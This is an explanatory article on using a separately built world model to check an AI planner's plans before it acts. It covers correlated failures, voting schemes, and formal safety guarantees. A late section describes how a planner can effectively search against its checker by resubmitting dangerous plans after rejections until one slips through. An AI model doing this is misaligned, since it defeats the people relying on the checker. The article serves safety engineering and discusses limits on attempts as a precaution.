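# Checking an AI planner's plans with an independent world model

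## World models, planners and the case for a second model

A world model predicts how the surroundings will change, given the present state and a proposed action. Engineers have long written such models by hand, as equations of motion. In most current research, a neural network learns the model from recordings of actions and their results. *World Model for Robot Learning* (Hou, Li and colleagues, 2026) surveys the uses in robotics, which range from choosing a robot's next movement to testing its behaviour in simulation.

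A machine that plans with a world model chooses its actions based on the model's predictions, including the wrong ones. Checking the plan with the same model repeats the errors. One remedy is to have a separately built model check the plan before the machine acts. This works to the extent that the two models make mistakes in different situations, and how to achieve that is an old problem in safety engineering.

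### How a planner uses a world model

A planner searches for actions that should reach a goal. It needs a world model and a way to score the model's predictions. *stable-worldmodel* (2026), which presents a software platform for this research, divides a learned world model into an encoder and a predictor. The encoder turns an observation, such as a camera image, into a latent state, which is a list of numbers that summarises the present state. The predictor computes the next latent state from the current one and an action. Feeding each predicted state back in with the next action produces a predicted path, or rollout. A separate cost function then measures how far the end of the path is from the goal.

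Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, writes the planner's task as a minimisation:

$$\min_{a_t,\dots,a_{t+H-1}} \mathbb{E}\left[\mathrm{dist}(z_{t+H}, z_g)\right], \qquad z_{k+1} \sim p_\theta(\cdot \mid z_k, a_k)$$

Here $z_t$ is the current latent state, $z_g$ is the latent state of the goal, $H$ is the number of steps the planner looks ahead, and $p_\theta$ is the learned model. The planner looks for the actions $a$ that bring the last predicted state closest to the goal. The expression uses only one observation of the real world, the one behind $z_t$, and $p_\theta$ predicts every later state.

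In practice, planners often search by guessing many plans and keeping the good ones. *Replanning in Planar Pushing with Learned Dynamics* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses a planner of this kind to push a T-shaped block across a simulated table. In each round, the planner tries 32 sequences of six actions, predicts twelve steps for each, and scores the block's predicted position and angle. It then uses the five best sequences to guide how it samples the next 32. Most such systems carry out only the beginning of the best plan, observe the result and plan again.

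The planner can handle safety by adding a term to its cost function or by applying a hard rule, for instance that no predicted state may put the robot within a metre of a person. It rejects any candidate plan whose predicted path breaks the rule. A verdict of "safe" therefore applies only to the predicted path. *Sampling-based Kinodynamic Planning with World Models* (2026) makes the same point about goals, that reaching the goal in the learned model does not guarantee reaching it in the real system.

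### A box on a slippery floor

Suppose a robot has to move a box to a mark on a warehouse floor. The edge of a loading dock lies 30 cm beyond the mark. The robot pushes the box and lets go 10 cm before the mark, and the box slides the rest of the way. A safety rule requires the box to stop at least 20 cm short of the edge.

A box that leaves the robot at speed $v$ slides a distance of $v^2/(2\mu g)$, where $g$ is the acceleration of gravity and $\mu$ the coefficient of friction between box and floor. The robot's world model learned from pushes on dry concrete, with $\mu$ around 0.5. This morning somebody mopped the floor, and $\mu$ is now 0.1. The planner considers three pushes:

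| Speed at release | Slide the model predicts | Slide the wet floor allows |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 m/s | 3 cm | 13 cm |
| 1 m/s | 10 cm | 51 cm |
| 2 m/s | 41 cm | 204 cm |

The edge is 40 cm from the point of release. The model predicts that the fastest push would send the box over the edge, the slowest would leave it well short of the mark, and a push at 1 m/s would stop it exactly on the mark, 30 cm from the edge. The planner chooses the 1 m/s push, but the box actually goes over the edge. The slowest push would have been safe and left the box closer to the mark.

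The safety check caught the one push that would have been dangerous on dry concrete. But it failed because the wet floor is a blind spot of the planner's own model, the model whose predictions the planner used to choose the plan. A blind spot is a kind of situation or effect that a model systematically fails to represent or predicts wrongly. *Discovering Blind Spots in Reinforcement Learning* (Ramakrishnan, Kamar and colleagues, 2018) uses the term for regions where a machine makes unexpected errors because its training environment does not match the real world.

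Approving the push at 1 m/s was a miss, which means that a model judged a dangerous plan safe. The opposite error is a false alarm, in which a model judges a safe plan dangerous. A model trained only on wet floors would raise a false alarm on a dry day, when the same push is harmless. *When World Models Lie* (2026) describes both errors in safety filters that rely on a world model, and treats overconfidence in unsafe regions as the more dangerous one. Both errors matter in judging a checker, since rejecting every plan would avoid all misses but make the checker useless.

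Frequent replanning gives limited protection against errors in the model. New observations correct the box's position in the model but not the friction, and once the robot lets go, it can no longer correct the box's motion. Zhang and colleagues' simulated controller replanned at every step and still succeeded a third less often on a slightly more slippery table.

### Why looking again does not help

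An operator might ask to see the plan before approving it. The screen shows a box that slides 10 cm and stops on the mark. This looks exactly like a good push, because the picture comes from the same predicted states that satisfied the safety rule. *Agentic World Modeling* (Chu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) calls such rollouts "model-relative", meaning that a path can be coherent throughout while departing from what the real environment would do. A more realistic picture would, if anything, make matters worse. An operator who has noticed the mop bucket will object to the plan with or without the animation.

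Running the model a second time is no better. Given the same weights, state and actions, a deterministic network computes the same path. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, point out that an ordinary program that has failed on a particular input will fail on it every time until somebody removes the fault. Some world models draw random samples, so two runs differ in detail. But if the model learned only from dry concrete, a thousand samples will cluster around 10 cm, and averaging them will make the estimated distance more precise but still wrong.

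A more thorough search is clearly worth having. *Measuring the Planner in Latent World Model Evaluation* (Yin, Xie and colleagues, 2026) divides a planning system's failures into model error and search error. Model error is the lowest failure rate that any planner could reach using only the given model, its cost function and a fixed amount of computation. Search error is the rest. Changing only the search method for three published world models cut failures from 135 to 61 in 1,188 trials, so at least 55% of the original failures had come from the search.

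However, it would not give the robot any information about the water. A planner that always pushes gently would save the box, and would count as better by this standard, but it could not work out from a model of a dry floor that the box needs a gentle push today. Searching harder can also make plans worse, because the search favours whatever the model rates too highly. Yin and colleagues exclude second learned models from their class of planners because these "bring knowledge that M lacks", M being the first model, and that added knowledge is the reason to use a second model.

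### Three places where a plan can go wrong

*Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 163 works, divides the operation of such a system into six stages, from collecting data to updating the model after deployment. Three places in this process matter most for judging a plan before anyone carries it out.

**The estimate of the present state may be wrong.** The camera may put the dock edge half a metre too far away. Even an accurate observation may be insufficient, because two different physical situations can give the same input. For example, a thin film of water can look just like dry concrete.

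**The prediction of what follows.** The system has the box, the mark and the edge in the right places and computes the wrong slide.

**The rule that defines harm** can leave out a hazard. Suppose the mark lies in front of a fire door, and the model correctly predicts that the box will stop there and block the exit. A rule that mentions only the dock edge doesn't count this as harm. Wang and colleagues distinguish this from an underestimated cost, where the rule covers the hazard but a bad forecast hides it, as with the box going over the edge.

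The wet floor can fall under either of the first two headings, depending on how the engineers built the model. If the model has a variable for the floor's condition and the encoder reads wet as dry, the state estimate is at fault. If every recorded push took place on dry concrete, the predictor is at fault, because it never learned what a wet floor does. A better sensor fixes the first fault, but even a perfect reading of the floor would not fix the second. Wang and colleagues would trace the second fault back to the training data, since they assign a failure to the earliest stage that went wrong.

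A second world model most directly tests the planner's prediction. It predicts a path from the same state and actions, which can then be compared with the planner's path. It tests the planner's state estimate only if it makes its own estimate from the raw observations or, better, from its own observations. If it starts from the latent state that the planner's encoder produced, it keeps any errors in that state, such as a misplaced edge.

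A second model mostly can't make up for a flawed rule. Even if it predicts the blocked fire door perfectly, the plan still passes, because the forecast is checked against the same rule. Adding another rule would help, but it would help just as much with the planner's own model. There is one exception. Wang and colleagues point out that a plan may show no violations simply because the model omits the relevant event. If a rule forbids hitting people and the planner's model has no people in it, the rule never applies. It can apply if the second model represents people.

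### Ways in which two models can differ

A checking model is a world model used to judge a plan after the planner has proposed it. It may or may not be independent of the planner's own model. Wang and colleagues say that its value as evidence depends on that independence, and warn that shared data and shared internal representations make models fail together. A common cause is anything two models share that makes them fail together.

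The table below orders the differences roughly by how much the builder has to change.

| What differs | What the two models still share | Result on the mopped floor |
|---|---|---|
| Random starting values | Data, architecture, sensors, training method | Both predict about 10 cm |
| Training data | Architecture, sensors, training method, and every situation missing from both sets of data | Depends on whether the new data include wet floors |
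| Architecture | Data, sensors | Probably about 10 cm again |
| Sensors | Often the same recorded situations, and the same beliefs among the builders about what matters | Can reveal the water, if the model has learned what the reading implies |
| Hand-written physics in place of learning | The state estimate and any physical constants taken from the same source | 51 cm with the friction of the wet floor, 10 cm with the old value |

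Training the second model from a different random start is the simplest change, but the evidence for it is weak. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports that two language models used to grade answers had error correlations of 0.36 to 0.39 when they differed only in their training seed, while different models in the same collection averaged 0.24. Grading text is very different from predicting how boxes slide, but the reason to expect shared errors is the same, because in both cases the models learn from identical material by an identical procedure. Zhang and colleagues' planner averages three networks, each with its own random start and resample of the recordings, but none of the three was trained on a slippery table.

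The changes that take the most effort may not bring the most benefit. *No One Representation to Rule Them All* (Gontijo-Lopes, Dauphin and Cubuk, 2021) compared 82 image classifiers with a standard one and counted the images that only one model of each pair got right. The count grew as the difference between the models went from random start to training settings, architecture, training objective and finally dataset. Changing the data therefore separated the errors more than changing the architecture did, which is the reverse of their order in the table. However, the new datasets were large collections that other people had gathered in other ways, and the models that diverged most tended to have a new training objective too. A fresh sample of the same dry-floor recordings would be a much smaller change.

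Training data from both wet and dry floors is not enough if the checking model's camera cannot tell them apart. The best the model can do is predict some chance of a 10 cm slide and some chance of a 51 cm one. A cautious rule would then correctly reject the push at 1 m/s today, but it would also raise a false alarm on every dry day. The model can avoid these false alarms without approving the push on wet floors only if it has another source of information, such as a force sensor in the robot's arm.

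A checker built on hand-written physics can repeat the planner's error, even though it uses no training data and so seems to differ most from the planner's own model. Chu and colleagues note that a physics engine can check whether a predicted movement is consistent with Newtonian mechanics. The formula for the sliding box is correct, but with $\mu = 0.5$ it gives 10 cm. If an engineer copies that friction value from the old configuration file, the checker will agree with the planner's model because both use the same wrong value. The formula's advantage is that its assumptions are easier to inspect. Wang and colleagues observe that a physics simulator may have explicit assumptions, whereas a learned one depends on its data and on how well it generalises. An engineer can look up the friction value, measure it, or vary it from 0.1 to 0.6 to find out which plans still work, but in a neural network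 the same assumption is spread over thousands of weights.

### N-version programming

Software engineers earlier placed the same hope in separately written programs. In N-version programming, which Liming Chen and Algirdas Avizienis introduced in 1977, several teams write programs separately from one specification, and the system takes a vote on the outputs. The method was founded on the conjecture that people who work separately will rarely make the same mistake. The specification has much the same role as the safety rule does for the box, because an omission in it affects every version. A planner with one checking model provides only two models to compare, so a disagreement shows that something is wrong but not which model is at fault. By 2001, Littlewood and colleagues could report clear evidence that diverse versions are somewhat more reliable than a single program, but the assumption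 that they fail independently had proved untenable, and specialists disagreed about the size of the gain.

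## What probability theory says about two models missing the same danger

A checking model is useful when it catches dangers that the planner's own model has missed. The two models' miss rates alone do not determine how often this happens. Two models that each miss 1% of dangerous plans may miss exactly the same plans, which makes the second one useless, or they may have no misses in common. Failure independence, which lies between these extremes, means that one model missing a dangerous plan makes the other neither more nor less likely to miss it. One in 10,000 dangerous plans would then get past both models.

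Independence would also make safety easier to prove. *When does 'Diversity' in Development Reduce Common Failures?* (Salako and Strigini, 2013) gives the example of a safety system in three versions, any of which can shut down the plant. If the versions failed independently, an engineer who had shown that each fails on at most one demand in 100 could conclude that all three fail together on at most one in a million. Testing for one failure in 100 takes a few hundred trials, while testing for one in a million takes millions.

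### The covariance of two misses

Consider only the dangerous plans that a planner might propose, each with its probability of coming up. Let $A$ be 1 if the planner's own model misses the plan and 0 if it does not, and let $B$ be the same for the checking model. Their averages are the two miss rates, $p_A$ and $p_B$. Then

$$P(\text{both miss}) = p_A\,p_B + \mathrm{Cov}(A,B)$$

The first term is the rate at which both models would miss a dangerous plan if their misses were independent. The covariance is positive if the models tend to miss the same plans and negative if they tend to miss different ones. The equation rearranges the definition of covariance, so it holds for any two models.

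The checking model matters most on the plans that the first model has wrongly approved. Its miss rate on those is

$$P(B \text{ misses} \mid A \text{ misses}) = p_B + \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(A,B)}{p_A}$$

If both models have the same miss rate $p$, and $r$ is the correlation coefficient between their misses, the checker misses a fraction $p + r(1-p)$ of the dangerous plans that the planner's own model misses. When misses are rare, this fraction is close to $r$. For example, if each model misses one dangerous plan in 1,000 and the correlation is only 0.1, the checker misses about 10% of those plans. If the misses were independent, it would miss 0.1% of them.

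A coincident failure occurs when two or more models or programs fail on the same case, for any reason. Kim, Vouk and McAllister, in *A Practical Implementation of Maximum Likelihood Voting*, call such failures correlated only when their rate differs significantly from the rate expected by chance. They also note that when a program has only two possible outputs, all wrong answers are identical, so comparing outputs cannot expose them. Verdicts of "safe" or "dangerous" have this weakness, but the predicted paths behind them can differ even when the verdicts agree. On the wet warehouse floor, one model might predict that the box slides 10 cm and another that it slides 18 cm. Both verdicts would be "safe" because the rule allows slides of up to 20 cm, but the gap between the predictions would be a reason to check the floor.

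### Why separately built models fail together

Models built by teams that never meet can still make related errors, as Eckhardt and Lee (1985) showed for software in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software Subject to Coincident Errors*. They treated writing a program as a random draw from all the programs that programmers might write to the same specification. For a learned world model, the draw would cover everything that could have turned out differently, such as which recordings the team collected and the random starting point of training.

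Let $\theta(x)$ be the chance that a model drawn in this way fails on case $x$. Later authors call this the difficulty of the case. On any one case, two separately drawn models fail independently, so both fail with probability $\theta(x)^2$. But nobody knows in advance which case $X$ will come up. Averaging over the cases gives

$$P(\text{both fail}) = E[\theta(X)^2] = \left(E[\theta(X)]\right)^2 + \mathrm{Var}(\theta(X))$$

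A single model fails with probability $E[\theta(X)]$, so the first term is the rate at which two models would fail together if their failures were independent, and the variance is the covariance in the previous formula. Because a variance is never negative, two models from the same process fail together, on average, at least as often as they would if they failed independently. The two rates are equal only if every case that can come up is equally difficult.

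Eckhardt and Lee compare this to tossing two similar coins. Under one condition each coin lands tails with probability 0.4, and under another with probability 0.6. If the two conditions are equally likely, each coin lands tails half the time, but both land tails with probability 0.26 instead of 0.25. Neither coin influences the other. But if one lands tails, the second condition is more likely, so the other coin is more likely to land tails too.

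The effect is far larger when a few cases are much harder than the rest. Suppose that in 99% of dangerous plans a separately built model misses the danger with probability 0.001. The remaining 1% involve something like a wet floor, which few builders' recordings cover, and there a model misses the danger half the time. The miss rate of one model is

$$0.99 \times 0.001 + 0.01 \times 0.5 = 0.00599$$

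and the rate at which two models both miss is

$$0.99 \times 0.001^2 + 0.01 \times 0.5^2 \approx 0.0025$$

If the two models' misses were independent, both would miss the same danger at a rate of 0.000036. The true rate is 0.0025, about 70 times higher. The second model misses about 42% of what the first one misses (0.0025 / 0.00599). The hard 1% of plans account for 83% of the first model's misses, and the second model misses half of those.

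An ordinary test would show that the checker misses 0.6% of dangerous plans, but not that it misses 42% of those the planner's own model also misses. The checker is still worth having because it cuts undetected dangers by more than half. A third model of the same kind would miss about half of what remained. But if no builder's recordings included a wet floor, $\theta$ would be close to 1 in the hard cases, and adding more models would barely help.

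Even moderately difficult cases can increase the number of programs a majority vote needs. Eckhardt and Lee calculated failure rates for majority votes using a distribution of $\theta$ that they considered reasonable but had no data to confirm. In this distribution, programs fail on average once in 5,000 cases, and no case causes more than a tenth of them to fail. The vote needs 17 programs to bring its failure rate below one in a billion, whereas it would need only five if the programs failed independently.

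Littlewood and colleagues doubt that anyone could estimate $\theta$ for a real software project, since this would take many separately developed programs. Retraining a neural network is much cheaper than hiring another team of programmers, so a developer could train fifty world models from different random starts and count how many fail on each test case. But this estimates $\theta$ only for the part of the process that varied. If all fifty learned from one set of dry-floor recordings, the developer can't tell from the count how often models trained on other recordings would fail.

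The formula also describes an average over possible pairs, and a particular pair can be much better or worse. Littlewood and colleagues construct a small example with four possible programs and five cases, in which a randomly chosen pair fails together on 0.37% of demands. Two of the four programs fail on exactly the same cases, so using both is no safer than using one. Another two have no failures in common. Someone who has built one planner and one checker therefore has to test that specific pair.

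Cases can differ in difficulty because of the way a program combines its results. Bishop (1995), in *Review of Software Design Diversity*, calls this effect error masking. Suppose a plan counts as dangerous if it breaks any of several rules. A model that wrongly predicts "no collision" still reaches the right verdict if it correctly predicts that the plan breaks the speed limit. Suppose also that, for 90% of the plans that would lead to a collision, two models both correctly predict that the plan breaks another rule, and that each model independently misses the collision with probability 0.1. Each model's verdict is then wrong for 1% of these plans. Both are wrong for $0.1 \times 0.1 \times 0.1$, or 0.1%, which is ten times the rate expected if the verdicts were independent. The rate is higher because both models' errors are masked in the same 90% of plans and can affect the verdict only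 in the remaining 10%. Comparing the models' predictions for each rule separately would remove this particular effect.

### When the builders share something

Eckhardt and Lee assume that the builders work in complete isolation, but their formula still covers some kinds of common background. Salako and Strigini point out that developers who learned from similar schools and textbooks can have the same blind spots without ever communicating. Eckhardt and Lee's model represents these as cases with a high $\theta$.

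Something further happens if the builders share an influence whose effect could have gone either way, such as a single set of recordings. Call the influence $E$. Salako and Strigini show that even on one fixed case the failures are then no longer independent:

$$\theta_{AB}(x) = \theta_A(x)\,\theta_B(x) + \mathrm{Cov}\left(\theta_A(x;E),\,\theta_B(x;E)\right)$$

Here $\theta_{AB}(x)$ is the chance that both models fail on case $x$, and $\theta_A(x;E)$ is the first model's chance of failing on it given the outcome of the shared influence.

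Consider, for example, one dangerous push on a wet floor. Suppose a collection of recordings has an even chance of including wet floors, and a model misses the danger with probability 0.1 if its training collection includes them and 0.9 if it doesn't. If the two builders collect recordings separately, each model misses the danger with probability 0.5, and both miss it with probability 0.25. If they train on the same collection, each model still misses it with probability 0.5, but both miss it with probability 0.41, the average of $0.1^2$ and $0.9^2$.

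The aim is to minimise the rate of joint misses, and lowering the correlation between the models is only one way to do that. Sharing data can also reduce joint misses, even though it makes the models' misses more alike. Suppose the builders each collect recordings and then pool them, so that wet floors are absent only if both collections lack them, which happens a quarter of the time. Each model now misses with probability 0.3, and both miss with probability $0.75 \times 0.1^2 + 0.25 \times 0.9^2 = 0.21$, compared with 0.25 for separate data. This happens even though the second model now misses 70% of what the first one misses, up from 50%. Salako and Strigini make the same point about specifications: correcting an error for all teams may introduce a common influence and still improve the system.

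### Two different methods

Littlewood and Miller extended the theory in 1989, in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, to versions that developers build by different methods. Each method has its own difficulty function. If method $A$ gives $\theta_A(x)$ and method $B$ gives $\theta_B(x)$, the chance that both models fail is

$$E[\theta_A(X)\,\theta_B(X)] = E[\theta_A(X)]\,E[\theta_B(X)] + \mathrm{Cov}(\theta_A(X), \theta_B(X))$$

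Eckhardt and Lee's result is the special case in which the two functions are the same. With different functions the covariance can be negative, because cases that are hard for one method may be easy for the other.

Go back to the example and suppose that each method has its own 1% of hard cases, with no overlap. One might be a learned model that fails on wet floors, and the other a physics simulator that fails on soft, deformable boxes. In the remaining 98% of cases both have a miss rate of 0.001. The joint rate is

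$$0.98 \times 0.001^2 + 2 \times 0.01 \times 0.5 \times 0.001 \approx 0.000011$$

This is less than a third of the independent rate, although each model's own miss rate is unchanged. Real methods will probably share some hard cases. The next table varies the overlap and keeps each model's miss rate at 0.599%.

| Share of hard cases in common | Both models miss | Share of the first model's misses that the second also misses | Compared with independence |
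|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.25% | 42% | 70 times as often |
| 10% | 0.026% | 4.3% | 7 times as often |
| 1% | 0.0036% | 0.6% | The same |
| None | 0.0011% | 0.18% | 0.3 times as often |

If the two methods share a tenth of their hard cases instead of all of them, the checker becomes almost ten times better, even though the failures remain strongly dependent. To fail together less often than independent models would, the methods must share fewer than one in a hundred of their hard cases. Littlewood and colleagues think nobody could currently justify assuming this for a real system. They think the covariance is probably positive, but still expect two models built by different methods to fail together less often than two built by the same method, provided the individual models are equally good.

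If a checker misses half of all dangerous plans at random, independently of the planner's model, the two together miss half of the planner's 0.00599, or about 0.003. Using a second model of the original kind instead would lower that to 0.0025. Littlewood and colleagues warn in general terms that a very different but much less reliable second version can be worse than one made in the same way as the first. Two individually weaker methods can also beat two better ones if their failures overlap less.

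According to the theory, the choice of a checking model should therefore depend more on which cases each model is likely to get wrong than on how different the two models look. For the box-pushing robot, this is a reason to train the checking model on wet-floor recordings rather than give it a new architecture.

### A vote of three, and what it does to testing

A single checker with a veto reduces misses but adds false alarms. If each of two models wrongly rejects 1% of safe plans, the pair rejects up to 2% of them. With three models, a majority vote can reduce both kinds of error. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, by Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) of Mobileye, which makes driving systems, argues that such a vote lets a car's sensing system be validated with far less test driving than it would otherwise need.

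Their argument needs something weaker than independence. By their Definition 32, two failure events $r_1$ and $r_2$ are "one side c-approximate independent" if

$$P(r_1 \text{ and } r_2) \le c\,P(r_1)\,P(r_2)$$

With $c = 1$, the events coincide no more often than independent events would. A larger $c$ allows them to coincide more often. Bishop measures the same ratio for pairs of software faults, dividing the actual joint rate by the rate expected under independence, and calls it the "dependency factor". In the example where cases were equally hard for both models, the ratio was 70.

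Three subsystems each judge whether a situation is dangerous, and the majority decides. The vote misses a danger only if at least two subsystems miss it. There are three possible pairs, and if each subsystem has a miss rate of at most $p$, each pair fails together with probability at most $cp^2$. Adding up the pairs gives

$$P(\text{the vote misses}) \le 3cp^2$$

The same bound holds for "ghosts", the paper's term for false alarms. Corollary 3 shows that the probability of either kind of error occurring is at most $6cp^2$.

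Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want safety-critical sensing errors to occur less than once in a billion hours of driving. Testing the complete system for this directly would take more than a billion hours, because a system that fails on average once in $N$ hours can get through $N$ hours without a failure. They prove that the chance of this is at least 13.5%, and for rare failures it is about 37%. The vote lets engineers instead test each subsystem separately against a much easier target. Setting $6cp^2$ equal to one in a billion gives the following figures.

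| $c$ | Permitted failure rate of each subsystem | Test hours at that rate, $1/p$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Once in 77,000 hours | 77,000 |
| 10 | Once in 245,000 hours | 245,000 |
| 100 | Once in 775,000 hours | 775,000 |
| 1,000 | Once in 2.4 million hours | 2.4 million |

The first row matches their conclusion that on the order of $10^5$ hours of data would be enough. Proper statistical confidence takes more data. According to figures from Littlewood and colleagues, being 99% sure that a failure rate is below one in 1,000 requires about 4,600 trials without a failure, so each entry in the last column would grow by a factor of about 4.6. The required hours rise only with the square root of $c$, so the saving is very large even at $c = 1{,}000$.

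Nobody knows $c$, and testing the subsystems separately can't measure it. Suppose that all three work perfectly except in one unusual hour in 39,000, perhaps with freezing fog, when each fails half the time. Each then fails about once in 78,000 hours and passes the test in the first row. But in that unusual hour, at least two of the three fail together half the time, so the majority vote also fails about once in 78,000 hours, nearly 13,000 times more often than intended. Here $c$ is 39,000. Under Eckhardt and Lee's model, if failures occur only in a share $h$ of cases that are all equally hard, $c$ is $1/h$. Fixing the easy failures therefore tends to reduce $h$ and increase $c$, so a value measured on an early, unreliable prototype may be much too low for the finished product.

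At these failure rates, running the three subsystems side by side would not show whether they fail independently. If each failed once in 77,000 hours and $c$ were 1,000, a given pair would fail together about once in six million hours. A joint test of 77,000 hours would almost certainly record no joint failures, just as it would with $c = 1$. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli argue that experiments cannot justify assuming independence for systems that must be this reliable. They calculate that if a system had a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour mission, it would take more than a million years of testing to see a single failure, or 114 years with 10,000 copies running at once.

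Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues instead support a low $c$ with an argument about sensors. Bad weather affects cameras but has little effect on radar. Irrelevant metal objects can mislead radar but are unlikely to mislead a camera. Fog disturbs both cameras and lidar, which measures distance with laser light, but they expect the camera to miss objects and the lidar to report objects that are not there, called ghosts. Their definition treats misses and ghosts separately, so these errors would not count as coincident.

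This is a plausible reason to expect a lower $c$ than with three cameras, but it doesn't provide a value. It also concerns the physics of the sensors more than the software that interprets their data. Littlewood and colleagues caution that using different sensors does not guarantee that design faults in the processing will be independent. *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help to Test for Super-Human Automated* (2021) reports small-scale experiments on this question. Neural networks performing the same recognition task still made correlated errors when they had separate data, architectures and training. Using different sensors, simulated with flat projections of three-dimensional digits, lowered the correlation more, but not enough to achieve the full reduction in test data.

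$c$ can be measured when failure rates are higher. If a planner's own model and a checking model each miss 1% of dangerous plans, a simulation with 10,000 dangerous plans should produce about one that both miss if their misses are independent, and about forty if $c$ is 40. Most current world models are unreliable enough for such a test. But the test has to include hard cases about as often as they occur in use, and a simulator that lacks wet floors will not produce any of the cases that involve them.

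### What changes when a planner searches

So far, cases have come up by chance. A planner's search, however, favours plans that its own model overrates.

Suppose a planner compares 100 plans. Each has a true value drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The model's score for each plan is its true value plus an error drawn independently from the same distribution. The errors average zero across all plans, so the model has no overall bias.

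The largest of 100 draws from a standard normal distribution is about 2.51 on average. The scores are more spread out, with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2}$, so the winning score averages $2.51 \times \sqrt{2} \approx 3.55$. True value and error contribute equally to the spread of the scores, so on average half of the winning score is error. The planner therefore finds a good plan, with a true value of about 1.77 on average, but overrates it by the same amount. With 10,000 plans, both averages would rise to about 2.72.

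Now a checking model scores the winner. Its error is just as large in general, and its correlation with the planner's error is $\rho$. Because the search selected for the planner's error, the checker's error on this plan averages $1.77\rho$. The gap between the two scores is therefore on average

$$1.77 - 1.77\rho = 1.77\,(1-\rho)$$

With $\rho = 0$ the checker reveals all of the overrating, and with $\rho = 0.5$ it reveals half. With $\rho = 0.9$ the average gap is only 0.18, which would be hard to notice in any single plan because the gap's standard deviation across plans is about 0.44.

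Assuming normal distributions is somewhat optimistic, because it implies that a wider search keeps finding plans that are truly better. But a blind spot can produce a few enormous errors. The top of a long list may then consist mostly of plans that the model overrates because of the blind spot, and searching further stops improving the true value. The extreme case is an adversarial plan, which the planner's model predicts will succeed but which fails when executed.

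Search also limits what a developer can learn from testing the two models on ordinary plans. Every miss rate in this section depends on how often each kind of case comes up, and the planner changes that. Littlewood and colleagues note that a program's reliability in one environment can't be predicted from its measured reliability in another. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues describe a similar problem with simulators. A simulator can predict accident rates accurately for one driving policy but fail for a new one that does something odd, confusing human drivers in a way the simulator does not represent. A covariance measured on random plans may also be too low for the plans that a strong planner selects. The test plans should come from the planner, and the developer should repeat the test after improving the search.

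All this assumes that the planner searches using only its own model. It might also use the checking model during the search, for instance by choosing the plan with the highest average of the two scores. If the two models' errors are uncorrelated, averaging makes the score more accurate, and the plan chosen from 100 has a true value of about 2.05, up from 1.77. But each model overrates that plan by 1.02 on average, so the gap between their scores averages zero. Comparing the scores no longer reveals the remaining overrating, because the search has selected for both models' errors.

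A planner can end up searching against the checker, even without access to its scores, if it proposes a new plan after each rejection. Suppose the checker misses 1% of dangerous plans, independently from plan to plan. If the planner submits 100 different dangerous plans, the chance that at least one gets through is $1 - 0.99^{100}$, or 63%. Similar plans tend to get similar verdicts, which lowers the figure, but a planner that learns from rejections can raise it by moving towards the kinds of dangerous plans the checker misses. The simplest precaution is to limit the number of attempts and hand over to a person, or stop the machine, when the limit is reached. A developer who wants to use both models in the search needs a third model, not used in the search, to judge the result.

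## Formal proposals to judge an AI agent's actions with a separate model

An AI agent that writes software or runs laboratory equipment can do harm in far more ways than a robot that pushes boxes, and nobody can test a checking model on all of them. Some researchers therefore want to replace measured miss rates with mathematical guarantees. In their proposals, a separate model judges each action before the agent carries it out, and a theorem bounds the chance that the model approves a harmful one. The guarantee holds only if the theorem's premises are true, and the most demanding premise is that the model, or at least one model in a large set, represents the danger correctly.

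### What a proof of safety covers

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) defines a family of designs with three parts: a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. The safety specification states which effects are acceptable. The verifier uses the world model to check whether the system meets the specification, and issues a certificate that others can check. In the strongest designs the certificate is a formal proof, while in weaker ones it gives an upper limit on the probability of a violation. The agent can remain an opaque neural network, because the verifier can examine an output without explaining how the network produced it.

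For the box in the warehouse, the specification could be a slide of at most 20 cm. If the world model is the sliding formula with a friction coefficient of 0.5, a push at 1 m/s has a one-line proof:

$$\frac{v^2}{2\mu g} = \frac{1}{2 \times 0.5 \times 9.81} \approx 0.10 \le 0.20$$

The box still goes over the edge on the wet floor even though the proof is correct, because the proof rules out mistakes only in the reasoning from the model to the verdict, not in the model itself.

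Dalrymple and colleagues therefore add the condition that the world model should cover every future effect that matters to the specification and, where feasible, overstate the range of what could happen. One method, which they suggest for human behaviour, is to give the model a set of possibilities without probabilities and have the verifier check each one. For the floor, the set could contain every friction coefficient from 0.1 to 0.6. The verifier then rejects the push at 1 m/s, and the fastest push it can approve is about 0.62 m/s. On a dry floor that push moves the box only 4 cm, which leaves it 6 cm short of the mark. The range is still an assumption, so the proof doesn't apply if somebody has spilled oil and the coefficient is 0.05.

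The guarantee can also account for possible errors in the model. If the model is wrong with probability at most $\epsilon$ at each step, Dalrymple and colleagues calculate that a plan with a proof covering $n$ steps meets the specification in the real world with probability at least $(1-\epsilon)^n$. For a 1,000-step plan with $\epsilon = 0.001$, that minimum is about 37%. The verifier can't supply $\epsilon$, which has to come from testing or expert judgement. Dalrymple and colleagues also recommend watching for signs that the model is wrong while the system runs, and switching to a simpler backup system whose own model makes weaker assumptions. In the warehouse example, those signs would have to appear before the robot lets go of the box.

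The proposals leave open who builds the world model. Engineers can write it by hand, as they do for aircraft controllers. A language model can write it as a program, or a learning system can infer it from data. Dalrymple and colleagues rank such options by how much safety they would provide, with a trained black-box simulator near the bottom and a model with a proven link to the laws of physics near the top. The ranking does not depend on whether the model's errors differ from the agent's.

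Their definition does not require a second model. They point out that automated planners can serve as "self-verifying AI systems", because they produce only plans that meet the specification. The planner's model is then also the checking model, so a blind spot in it affects both the plan and the proof. Something similar could happen if one language model both ran the agent and wrote the world model, although an engineer could at least read the resulting program.

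### Taking the worst of several theories

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, replace the single world model with many candidate theories. A theory here is a complete probabilistic account of how the observations arise, together with the probability of harm after each possible action. Every theory $\tau$ starts with a prior weight $P(\tau)$, and observations $D$ change the weights by Bayes' rule:

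$$P(\tau \mid D) \propto P(\tau)\prod_{z \in D} P_\tau(z)$$

A theory gains weight relative to the others when it assigned a higher probability than they did to what happened. When the agent proposes an action, each theory gives a probability of harm, and the guardrail has to combine these into one number and compare it with a limit.

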